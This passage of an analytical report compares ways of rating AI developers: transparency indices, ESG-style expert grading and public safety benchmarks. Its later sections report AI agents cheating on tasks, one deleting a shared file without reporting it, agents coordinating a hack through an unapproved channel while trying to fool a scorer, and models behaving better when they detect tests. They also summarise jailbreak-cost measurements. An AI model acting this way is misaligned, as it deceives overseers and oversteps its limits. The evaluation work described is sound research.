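The average was also higher because the team scored only the 14 companies, out of 19 contacted, that agreed to write a report. But all eight developers that appeared in both editions improved, by 19 points on average. Companies published facts in direct answer to specific questions, which is fairly good evidence that a fixed list can get companies to disclose information. The G7 questionnaire was less effective, partly because a company could answer a question about testing with a link. The index team urges companies to write answers that make sense on their own.

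No 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December 2026. In July, the project's home page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), still listed the December 2025 edition as the latest. Wan and colleagues expected the next edition to show more openness about training data, because the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of that data.

### Why the average fell in 2025

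The average score on the index dropped by 17 points between 2024 and 2025. Most of the drop came from a change in which companies the index covered, though Stanford announced the results under the title *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*.

Most of the 17-point drop in the average score came from a change in which companies were scored. The nine companies in both editions fell by only about six points on average, from about 55 to 49. The five developers that left the index had averaged about 63 in 2024, while the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22.

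The six-point fall is an average across nine companies whose scores changed very differently. IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, from 56 to 72. The other seven lost 15 points on average. Mistral fell from 55 to 18, Meta from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35.

New criteria explain part of this. The team kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. It made several indicators stricter because the old versions had rewarded disclosures that were not useful. For example, a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in terms as broad as "text generation". It now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for in the later stages of development. The team also added topics that had become more important since 2023, such as training data written by other AI models, and asked more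 about the companies themselves, such as how they organise their staff.

Some of the changes made points easier to earn. For several kinds of training data, companies now have to name only their five largest sources. If a company does not know how much energy its training used because its cloud provider has the figure, it can earn the point by explaining that.

Some companies, however, withdrew information. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power. Neither company gave the equivalent information in 2025. OpenAI had also described how it warned, suspended and banned users who broke its rules, but its documentation for the newer o3 model included much less detail about this.

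Other losses are harder to classify. Mistral lost the point awarded for releasing model weights because its flagship model was now closed. That is a change in its business, and Mistral did not hide anything it used to reveal.

Nobody can tell how much of the six points came from stricter criteria and how much from real withdrawals, because the team published only examples of withdrawals, not a total, and did not publish 2025 scores on the old indicators. Stanford University (2025) sensibly told readers to keep the change in criteria in mind.

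Participation is better evidence of a decline than the average score, because it does not depend on how the team worded its indicators. The share of companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74 to 30 per cent, although the team approached a somewhat different group each time. One company replied that its staff were too busy. Another thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses, but the three highest scorers all sell to businesses. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined, and the team did not score them. It did score Anthropic and xAI, although they did not write reports either.

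### Keeping a metric stable or keeping it meaningful

The team expected this problem from the start and planned in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) to adjust the indicators as the technology and the policy debate changed.

A stable list lets readers see whether a company has changed and helps companies learn what to publish. AI21 Labs went from 25 to 75 points between the first two editions, which used the same list. Emissions reporting has these advantages almost automatically, because a tonne of carbon dioxide meant much the same in 2018 as in 2013.

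Questions about AI go out of date quickly. If the index had kept its 2023 list, companies would still earn points for "text generation" and none for explaining where their synthetic data came from. The scores would be comparable from year to year but would measure less and less of what readers need to know. A new list fixes that, but its scores can't be compared with those from earlier years.

There is a way to keep more of both, which statisticians use when they update the basket of goods in a price index. They price the old basket and the new one for the same period, so that they can separate a change in prices from a change in the basket. The index team could do the same by scoring companies on both lists in the year of a change. Suppose a company gets these scores:

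> 2024, old list: 60
>
> 2025, old list: 55
>
> 2025, new list: 45

Of its 15-point fall, five points would come from disclosing less and ten from the new list. Without the middle score, a reader would see only the total.

Double scoring would take a lot of work, since the 2025 edition already took the team a year. Keeping a fixed core of perhaps 30 indicators and changing the rest would take less. The nine indicators carried over into 2025 are too few, because one changed answer would move a nine-item score by 11 percentage points. The team had good reasons to change the list, but with a larger overlap, it could have shown how much of the decline was real.

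### Scores and effort

The seven companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, and the six that did not averaged 25. A company that writes its own report can include facts that outsiders would not find, such as how its teams are organised. Secretive companies may also be less willing to write one.

Wan and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with six indicators that depend on something public, such as whether anyone can download the model. On those, the companies without their own reports earned about three-quarters as many points as the others. Across all 100 indicators, they earned less than half as many. Six indicators are limited evidence, but these companies probably are more secretive, and the work of writing a report seems to matter too.

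Effort also includes learning what the scorers want. In 2025 the team gave companies a sample answer for each indicator for the first time, and nearly all of IBM's answers copied the format. This makes answers easier to compare, but it also means that part of a score reflects how many hours a company's staff spent on the form.

### IBM's 95

IBM has the highest score in the history of the index, and it disclosed some things that no other company did. For example, only IBM named the sources of its licensed data. It also estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million to build, of which only $2 million went to the final training run.

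IBM presents the result as more than a measure of disclosure. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* opens with it, and the company also advertises its top ranking on a page called *Granite trust, safety and security*. (Stanford has research partnerships with IBM and Google, which the team disclosed and said had no effect on the scores.)

IBM's answers on safety have less substance than its score suggests. Its threshold for releasing a model is an average of 0.8 on AttaQ, a test developed by its own researchers, and the model it reported on averaged about 0.85. The test covers seven risks, including explicit content, discrimination and violence, but not biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. That may be reasonable for a small model, but the AttaQ score reveals little about the severe risks in the Seoul commitments. IBM is also one of the eight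 Seoul signatories that have not published a proper safety framework.

IBM earned the point for disclosing how it reduces risks in the later stages of training with a single sentence: "Safety risks are addressed during the SFT phase of alignment." (SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, means training a model on examples of good answers.) A company can satisfy a fixed indicator with a sentence almost as empty as boilerplate if the rule requires only that it name its method.

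The rules also give points for admitting that a practice does not exist. Suppose an invented company published this:

> No outsider evaluated our model before release, and we hired nobody to assess its risks. We do nothing to reduce those risks. We have no risk thresholds for releasing a model and no measures to prevent theft of its weights.

It would earn eight points, one for each indicator on outside evaluation, mitigation, theft and thresholds. IBM earned seven. No company in the index earned all eight, because one indicator requires a company to publish the code and prompts for testing its mitigations unless it has no mitigations.

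### Why the frontier developers scored in the middle

Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon did better on the ten indicators for risks and mitigations than on the index as a whole, while Google, Meta and xAI did worse:

| Company | Total score (out of 100) | Risks and mitigations (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 9 |
| Writer | 72 | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 6 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 7 |
| Google | 41 | 3 |
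| Amazon | 39 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 7 |
| Meta | 31 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 0 |

Anthropic and OpenAI tied for second on these ten indicators. Most of the points they lost were for what goes into their models, where each earned at most three out of 34. Google told the team that exact figures for computing power could help competitors work out its methods, and copyright lawsuits give developers a reason not to disclose their training data. A developer can withhold both kinds of information and still test its models carefully.

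Expert graders who assess safety itself rank the companies differently. The Future of Life Institute puts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind at the top, and Anthropic and OpenAI also led in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

Wan and colleagues think the big developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. Companies that sell mainly to businesses have more to gain, because a business that builds on a model takes on some of its risks and may ask where the data came from, while few people choose a chatbot on that basis.

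### The case for measuring disclosure

Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* does not claim that the index measures safety. It explains that the index does not rate corporate responsibility and that a company earns the point for disclosing a practice even if the practice is bad.

Without this rule, a company that admitted to a bad practice would lose points, so it would do better to leave the answer blank, and the public would learn less. The invented company above would deserve its eight points for candour, and regulators and customers would know what to worry about. The rule also means that scorers don't have to agree on what counts as safe, which is why two of them can usually reach the same answer. The team leaves it to policymakers, journalists and customers to judge the practices.

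This defence works for people who read the reports but not for those who see only the total. A total of 95 gives equal weight to the water a company used in training and to its thresholds for dangerous models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) warns that companies can look safe by complying with formal metrics that do little to improve safety. Publishing a separate score for the risk indicators next to the total would make it harder for companies to look safe this way.

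Critics have questioned the index since its first month, when the AI researcher Nathan Lambert published *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023). The index's team later had him review the 2025 indicators.

In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) built a rival score, based partly on the index, that gives 45 per cent of the weight to safety evaluations and critical risks. A company therefore loses more points for leaving out safety information than it would under the Stanford index. But both systems score how complete the documentation is, so a company could also gain more points under the new one by fully describing a weak safety test.

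## ESG ratings and the AI Safety Index

The transparency index adds up yes/no answers about what a company discloses. Rating agencies reduce many indicators and a lot of prose to one grade for how well a company behaves. Investors have bought such ratings on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters since the 1980s. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has similarly graded AI developers on safety since 2024.

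A grade is much quicker to read than a long report, but somebody has to choose what goes into the grade. ESG raters choose so differently that one may call a company a leader while another rates it below average.

### Why ESG ratings disagree

An ESG rater uses a company's reports and outside sources to score the company on dozens or hundreds of indicators, then combines the scores. Credit raters do something similar for a company's debts, and they nearly always agree. Their ratings have a correlation of 0.99, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

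*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six prominent ESG raters on the 924 companies that all six had rated in 2014. Correlations between pairs of raters averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. They were lowest for governance, averaging 0.30.

Credit raters all predict whether borrowers will fail to repay, and they can later check their predictions. Berg (2025) expects ESG ratings to keep diverging because they have no single measurable outcome. Safety ratings of AI developers have the same problem, since catastrophes are too rare to show which rater was right.

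To find out where the disagreement came from, Berg and his co-authors sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water and lobbying. They estimated how much weight each rater gave to each category, then divided the disagreement between three sources:

- *Scope*: the raters cover different topics (38 per cent of the disagreement).
- *Measurement*: they cover the same topic but measure it differently (56 per cent).
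- *Weight*: they disagree about how important each topic is (6 per cent).

Suppose two invented raters, North and South, score a cement company from 0 to 100. North covers labour practices and water, and judges labour practices by staff turnover, which is low. South judges them by the number of court cases that workers have brought, which is high. It also covers lobbying, where the company does badly. Changing one thing at a time leads from North's score to South's:

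| Step | Labour | Water | Lobbying | Weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North's rating | 80 | 60 | Not covered | Half each | 70 |
| Judge labour by court cases (measurement) | 40 | 60 | Not covered | Half each | 50 |
| Add lobbying (scope) | 40 | 60 | 20 | A third each | 40 |
| Use South's weights (weight) | 40 | 60 | 20 | 40%, 20%, 40% | 36 |

Measurement accounts for 20 points of the 34-point gap, scope for 10 and weight for 4. The split depends somewhat on the order of the steps, because the three sources interact. Neither rater made a factual or arithmetic error.

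The small share for weight is surprising because the raters' priorities differ a lot. KLD's three most important categories were climate risk, product safety and executive pay, while Moody's were diversity, environmental policy and labour practices. One likely reason is that companies that score well in some categories tend to score well in others, so moving weight between categories changes little.

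Differences in measurement are harder to remove. Raters did not fully agree even on whether a company belonged to the UN Global Compact, a public list of companies that support a set of principles. The correlation between their assessments was 0.92 on that question and 0.59 on whether the same person was both chair and chief executive. Two of the raters tended to reach opposite conclusions about lobbying.

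Berg and his co-authors also found a *rater effect*, or halo effect, in which a company that a rater scored highly in one category was more likely to get high scores from the same rater in the others. This explained 15 per cent of the variation in category scores, after allowing for the company and the category being scored. An analyst who already thinks well of a company may read its water policy more generously.

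### More disclosure, more disagreement

One might expect raters to agree more when companies tell them more. Studies of credit ratings and profit forecasts have found exactly that. Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2019), in *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?*, found the opposite for ESG ratings. (The lead author is Dane Christensen, who did not write the mine-safety study.)

"Why Is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder ..." compares ratings from MSCI, Thomson Reuters and Sustainalytics for 5,637 companies between 2004 and 2016, and uses a separate score for how much each company disclosed. The more a company disclosed, the further apart its ratings were. The pattern also held within individual companies over time. After a country or stock exchange made ESG disclosure compulsory, disagreement about the affected companies grew relative to disagreement about other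 companies, which suggests that disclosure was at least part of the cause.

Their explanation is that raters tend to assume the worst when a company says nothing about an issue that most of its industry reports on, and to assume the industry average when hardly anyone reports on it. Raters use much the same rules of thumb, so they agree about companies that disclose nothing. Once a company publishes its injury rate, each rater has to decide whether the rate is good. If the company also publishes deaths and lost working days, one rater may rely on the injury rate and another on the deaths.

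After the software company Workday adopted new GRI guidelines, its sustainability report for 2015 grew from 54 to 98 pages. Thomson Reuters then raised its environmental rating of the company, MSCI lowered its rating, and Sustainalytics did not change its own.

The result does not justify less disclosure by companies. If two raters both give a score of 50 to a company that discloses nothing, they agree without knowing anything about it. Disagreement over a published figure shows that nobody has settled what a good figure would be, which was already true before the company published it.

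In a post for the Principles for Responsible Investment, an investor network, Christensen and his co-authors distinguished between inputs, such as having a diversity policy, and outcomes, such as the share of women a company employs. Raters disagreed more about outcomes, and extra disclosure increased disagreement most for outcomes. They worry that raters may concentrate on inputs, which are easier to agree on but may have no real effect. A rater who gives credit for having a safety framework faces the same temptation to favor inputs over outcomes.

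### How the AI Safety Index works

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six domains. Most of the evidence is public, and the institute also sent each company a 35-question survey. It compiled everything it had found by 3 June 2026 into grading sheets, which it has published, and gave them to seven outside experts.

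The experts gave each company a letter grade in each domain, though some experts did not grade every domain. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators within a domain. The institute converted the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged them within each domain and then averaged the six domains. It published the averages and selected comments but kept each expert's grades confidential.

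| Company | Score | Grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | No |
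| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | No |

The existential safety domain covers plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. It was the weakest domain across the industry. The reviewers thought even the three leaders had no explicit strategy and scored above the rest mainly for their research and their support for outside researchers.

The letter grades obscure some differences between the numerical scores. The institute seems to round scores down to the nearest letter grade, so OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points and got a C, the same grade as Google DeepMind, which scored 0.27 points lower. (The institute's text calls OpenAI's grade a C+ in one place.) But scores that depend on a few people's judgement are unlikely to be accurate to two decimal places.

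Averaging the domains gives them equal weight, even though information sharing has ten indicators and existential safety has four. If a reviewer treats all the indicators in a domain as equally important, each existential safety indicator counts for 4.2 per cent of the overall score and each information sharing indicator for 1.7 per cent.

An average also lets a company offset a weakness with an unrelated strength. *The Signal in the Noise* (Berg, Jay and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a company that scores 60 for its treatment of women and 20 for its treatment of LGBTQ+ people, averaging 40. The company could keep its 40 by treating women worse and LGBTQ+ people a little better, a trade most people would find unacceptable. Similarly, if Anthropic's existential safety grade fell from D+ to D-, raising its information sharing grade from B+ to A would more than offset the drop. No amount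 of openness about a model would compensate for losing control of it, so readers should look at the domain grades before the overall grade.

### Weakened promises to pause

The reviewers' sharpest criticism was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger threshold. Anthropic's change was the most prominent, but one reviewer noted that OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors. The reviewers thought Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

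Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But each would do so only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. The Future of Life Institute points out that the three companies have not defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

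The criticism fairly describes what changed, and Zhu, who counted the revisions, also found that companies mostly weakened their existing commitments. It is harder to say whether the changes made anyone less safe. Anthropic argued that if only careful developers paused, less careful ones would set the pace. The reviewers answer that conditional promises give every developer an excuse to wait for the others. Both arguments depend on what competitors would have done, which nobody has observed.

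Anthropic's safety framework still got the best grade, a B-. The grade shows that reviewers preferred it to its rivals' frameworks, but readers would need the reviewers' comments to learn that Anthropic had withdrawn its main promise.

### Credit for taking part

Half of the ten indicators on information sharing concern joining, signing or answering something:

- reporting to the G7's Hiroshima process
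- signing the EU's code of practice
- the Seoul commitments
- answering the institute's own survey
- endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely

Raters can easily agree on whether a company has joined or signed an initiative, as ESG raters nearly did on membership of the UN Global Compact. But joining shows little about what a company does afterwards. A company can answer the G7 questionnaire with little detail, and some Seoul signatories never published a framework. The statement on superintelligence is a different kind of item, because a company could refuse to sign it on policy grounds and still disclose everything about its models.

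The reviewers seem to have noticed this. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral have not published safety frameworks, and one reviewer dismissed the credit for signing commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". Even so, Z.ai and Alibaba got a D- for safety frameworks, partly because they have dedicated safety teams. xAI has published a framework and got a D, only one step higher, which suggests the reviewers thought little of it.

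The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. They averaged 1.83, while the four that did not answer averaged 0.58. Some of the gap probably reflects real differences in safety, since a company that takes safety seriously is more likely to have someone available to answer. But the survey also let companies report things that outsiders could not find. Meta and Google DeepMind, for example, used it to share details of their whistleblowing policies.

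Answering the survey also earned credit directly. If a reviewer weighted the ten information-sharing indicators equally, a top score of 4.0 on the survey item would add about 0.07 to the overall score (4.0 ÷ 10 ÷ 6). Z.ai answered the survey and finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba, which did not, so the order of fifth and sixth place is not meaningful.

Companies appear to care about the index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* quotes Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, as saying that the index was affecting discussions inside companies and that the survey had drawn little interest at first. But Tegmark runs the project, and xAI stopped answering the survey this year after taking part in every earlier edition.

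Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add whatever safeguards they need. This is a reasonable objection to how the index treats its models' behaviour in tests, since a business may well add its own filters. But it does not explain why Mistral has not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul, or why the reviewers found that its leaders play down severe risks.

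### Do the safety and transparency rankings agree?

Eight companies appear in both the AI Safety Index and the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores only disclosure. The table ranks only those eight. Its transparency ranking follows the order in which Wan and colleagues list the companies, which appears to be by score.

| Company | Rank for safety | Rank for transparency | Difference | Difference squared |
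|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Google | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| xAI | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Mistral | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar the two orders are. If *d* is the difference between a company's two ranks and *n* is the number of companies, it is

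> 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 18) ÷ (8 × 63) = 0.79

A value of 1 would mean identical orders. The two rankings are therefore quite similar, and without DeepSeek the correlation would be 0.93.

DeepSeek comes fourth for transparency and seventh for safety, and most of the gap is probably because the two indexes cover different things. The transparency index gives points for releasing a model's weights and describing its architecture and training methods, and DeepSeek releases its weights. The AI Safety Index has no equivalent indicators. It instead covers tests for dangerous capabilities, safety frameworks and plans for controlling advanced AI, and DeepSeek got an F in all three domains.

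The two assessments also differ in date, since Wan and colleagues had finished scoring before October 2025 and the safety grades use evidence up to June 2026. In the safety index's previous edition, from December 2025, xAI ranked fourth and Meta sixth. Using that edition would make xAI at least as big a mismatch as DeepSeek, because xAI ranked last of these companies for transparency.

The correlation of 0.79 is higher than that between any two of the ESG raters, but this doesn't mean that AI raters have solved the problem. Berg and his co-authors compared scores for 924 companies, many of them similar, whereas some of the eight AI developers publish long safety reports and others publish almost nothing on safety. Differences that large make it easier to agree on an order. The AI Safety Index also leaves out IBM, which might have been the biggest mismatch because it scored 95 for transparency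 but has no proper safety framework.

The two indices are also supposed to measure different things, so their close agreement may partly mean that the safety grades are measuring disclosure. Both rely mostly on what companies publish, so a company with good practices it doesn't publish would do badly in both. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety.

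### Can experts see through empty claims?

The best argument for expert grading is that experts can give little credit for claims they don't believe. For example, the transparency index gives a point for disclosing a whistleblower protection policy, whatever happens to people who use it. The safety reviewers could compare policies with conduct. They found Meta's policy reasonable on paper but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. They also thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba had not lived up to their policies.

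Experts can also consider context. Chinese developers publish few voluntary commitments, perhaps partly because they expect the government to set the rules, so the institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese law for each domain. A yes/no item on voluntary commitments would have scored this difference as a lack of care. The reviewers also used unflattering information that companies disclosed about themselves. OpenAI revealed that outside testing of its model finished only after the company had used it widely in-house, and the institute now recommends that OpenAI assess a model's risks before such use.

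But reviewers can also use their discretion unevenly. Military use of AI was a new indicator this year. By the institute's account, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all reversed earlier bans on military use, and xAI had promised to deploy its models for the military "without ideological constraints". Yet the reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, which they criticised for "questionable military engagements" although it had kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic still got the highest grade in that domain, so the criticism may have had little effect on its grade, but outsiders have no way to find out.

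The averaged grades also don't show how much the reviewers agreed. Two reviewers who give a company a B and an F average 1.5, the same as two who give it a C- and a D+, but the first pair clearly disagree about something important. The institute does report one such disagreement, over whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some reviewers found little to assess, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation. It is unclear how often reviewers disagreed like this elsewhere. The transparency index and the study of the White House promises both report how often their scorers agreed.

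The reviewers may also have shown a halo effect like the one among ESG raters. Anthropic leads five of the six domains, and OpenAI leads the sixth, risk assessment. Anthropic may deserve its lead, but reviewers who admired its research might also have judged its governance documents more generously. Nobody can test for this without the reviewers' individual grades. Axios noted that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. On the institute's website, one of them, Stuart Russell, accuses companies of planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". A panel with different views might have given higher grades, particularly for existential safety, though perhaps it would have ranked the companies in much the same order.

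The indicators have been much more stable than the transparency index's, since 35 of the 37 come from the previous edition. But grades may still not be comparable if reviewers can change the weights between editions.

Most of this would be easy to improve. The institute could publish the individual grades without names and say roughly what each reviewer weighted most. Readers could then see where the panel was divided, and researchers could check for a halo effect. With only seven reviewers, readers might identify some of them from their opinions, but several already criticise the companies publicly under their own names.

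Berg, Jay and colleagues oppose making all ESG raters use the same method, because that would lock in an imperfect measure and make it easier for companies to manipulate. They recommend that regulators standardise what companies disclose and require raters to explain their methods, so that any remaining disagreement between raters is about opinions rather than facts. The same approach would suit AI safety. If every developer had to publish when its tests finished and who checked them, the reviewers would no longer have to guess what a company's silence meant and could focus on judging whether the tests were any good.

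## Safety tests of models and proposed figures for company practice

Anyone who grades AI developers has to rely largely on what the developers publish. Testers can avoid this by giving every company's models the same tasks and counting the results. Crash testers similarly need a car but no access to the factory.

### Three rankings from 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, published its Safety Index on 1 December in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index combines five evaluations of how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The harmless requests matter because a model that refused everything would otherwise get the top score. The index averages the two results but gives more weight to refusals of harmful requests.

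Suppose a model's overall score gives two-thirds of the weight (an invented figure) to refusing harmful requests and the rest to answering harmless ones. Model A refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests but answers only 60 per cent of harmless ones, while Model B scores 95 per cent on both. Model A scores higher on refusals, but Model B scores higher overall, by 95 to 86.

The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right response depends on judgement or context. Nvidia and Microsoft, which make models themselves, helped develop the list of risks it is based on. The testers access closed models through the developer's own service but run open-weight models without any safety filters. An attacker would face the same conditions, since anyone can run a downloaded model without filters, but this means a closed model's score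 partly reflects the filters around it.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has a wider scope, with 17 tests and reports on 78 models. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model works through 25 scenarios several times, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one of them, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. These are some of the results:

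| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 |

Google's models alone cover most of the range. Neither Google's safety framework nor its C in the AI Safety Index could have revealed this, because both describe the company as a whole.

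The order near the top is less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 4 per cent, with a margin of error from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. A model that cheated every time in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the rest would score 4 per cent. The order also depends on the test. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

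FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures a model's safeguards by estimating how much an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines this as a jailbreak that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as cyberattacks. The estimated cost was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the cost above $14,000, at least 240 times the figure for Grok.

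A price is easy to understand, and a government could set a minimum. But FAR.AI bases its prices on an attacker who makes little effort, and the testers held back some attacks. The prices also depend on FAR.AI's tools, so they may fall as the tools improve even if the model stays the same. If the estimate includes what a developer charges for each query, the developer could improve its figure by charging more.

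*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that developers have usually compared a new model's safeguards with those of the previous version. A company can truthfully report steady improvement that way and still be far behind its competitors, a gap that running the same test on every company's models reveals.

FAR.AI's results, which do not rely on the companies' reports, also put Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in much the same order as the AI Safety Index. This is some evidence that the index's grades reflect more than disclosure, but it is modest because the comparison covers only four companies and the index's reviewers also saw some test results.

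### What public tests leave out

The hypothetical company that released Model D six days before its tests ended would get the same score as one that had waited, because the model is the same either way. The score does not show who approved the early release or what they knew at the time. A tester who only sends requests to a model also cannot learn whether a thief could copy its weights, or whether the company has enough safety staff to investigate a warning.

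Public tests also use the version the public gets. Anthropic's biological filters were off for contractors for eleven months, but a tester using the ordinary service would have found them working. Models a company keeps for itself, such as Anthropic's "Model 2", do not appear in public rankings.

The Hugging Face hack began with OpenAI's internal use of its agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines how the agents coordinated it over several days through an unapproved message board. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other took part. They were working on a cybersecurity test and looking for ways to deceive its automatic scorer. Four months later, OpenAI's newest model had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table. The company may well have made real progress, but the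 cheating rate does not show what its agents are now allowed to do inside the company.

### How a good score can mislead

The simplest way to get a good score is to train on the test. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, give a formula for how much a single question helps to tell models apart:

> d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty and c is the ability of the best models. The function φ is highest when the two match, because a question that every model passes or every model fails does not distinguish between them. The term z runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the question has leaked into training data or how far developers have optimised for it. A question whose difficulty matches the best models' ability keeps a fifth of its value if z is 0.8.

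Developers can raise z by training on similar questions without copying any, and they may do so unintentionally. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies report results on various alignment tests but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. Google's accidental penalty on its model's reasoning had much the same effect. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model also applies, because developers can't spend the same time on both the kinds of request that a ranking counts and the kinds it leaves out.

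Another problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. OpenAI has said that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*. If a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, then

> measured rate = real rate × (1 − share of tests it recognises)

Suppose two models never cheat when they recognise a test. One cheats in 10 per cent of real tasks and recognises half of all tests, so it cheats in 5 per cent of tests. The other cheats in 20 per cent of real tasks but recognises 90 per cent of tests, so it cheats in only 2 per cent of them. The second model gets the better score even though it cheats twice as often in real tasks. More capable models are probably better at spotting tests, so this error could favour the newest models in a ranking. It is unclear how much it affects Gray Swan's results.

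**Saturation.** Tests also wear out as models improve. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page marks a well-known test of 400 harmful requests as saturated, and Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* page does the same for a set of 100 blunter ones. Both draw on results for 81 models. For HarmBench, Stanford AIMS uses a standard formula, the Rasch model, in which the chance that a model passes a question is

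> p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − z))

In this formula, θ is the model's strength and z is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly, and a one-unit gain in strength raises that to 73 per cent. If the model is already four units above the question, the same gain barely changes its score, because its chance rises only from 98.2 to 99.3 per cent.

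The saturated version of HarmBench puts each harmful request to the model directly, whereas the original test also tried to bypass the model's safeguards. Most models now refuse a plain request, but FAR.AI's prices show that they still differ enormously under attack. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) included HarmBench to measure resistance to jailbreaks. A company that quotes a high score on the plain version today discloses very little about that resistance.

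Some safety scores rise mainly because models become more capable. The 2024 paper *Safetywashing* found that models' safety scores rose with their general ability scores on many tests. A developer could therefore present ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety.

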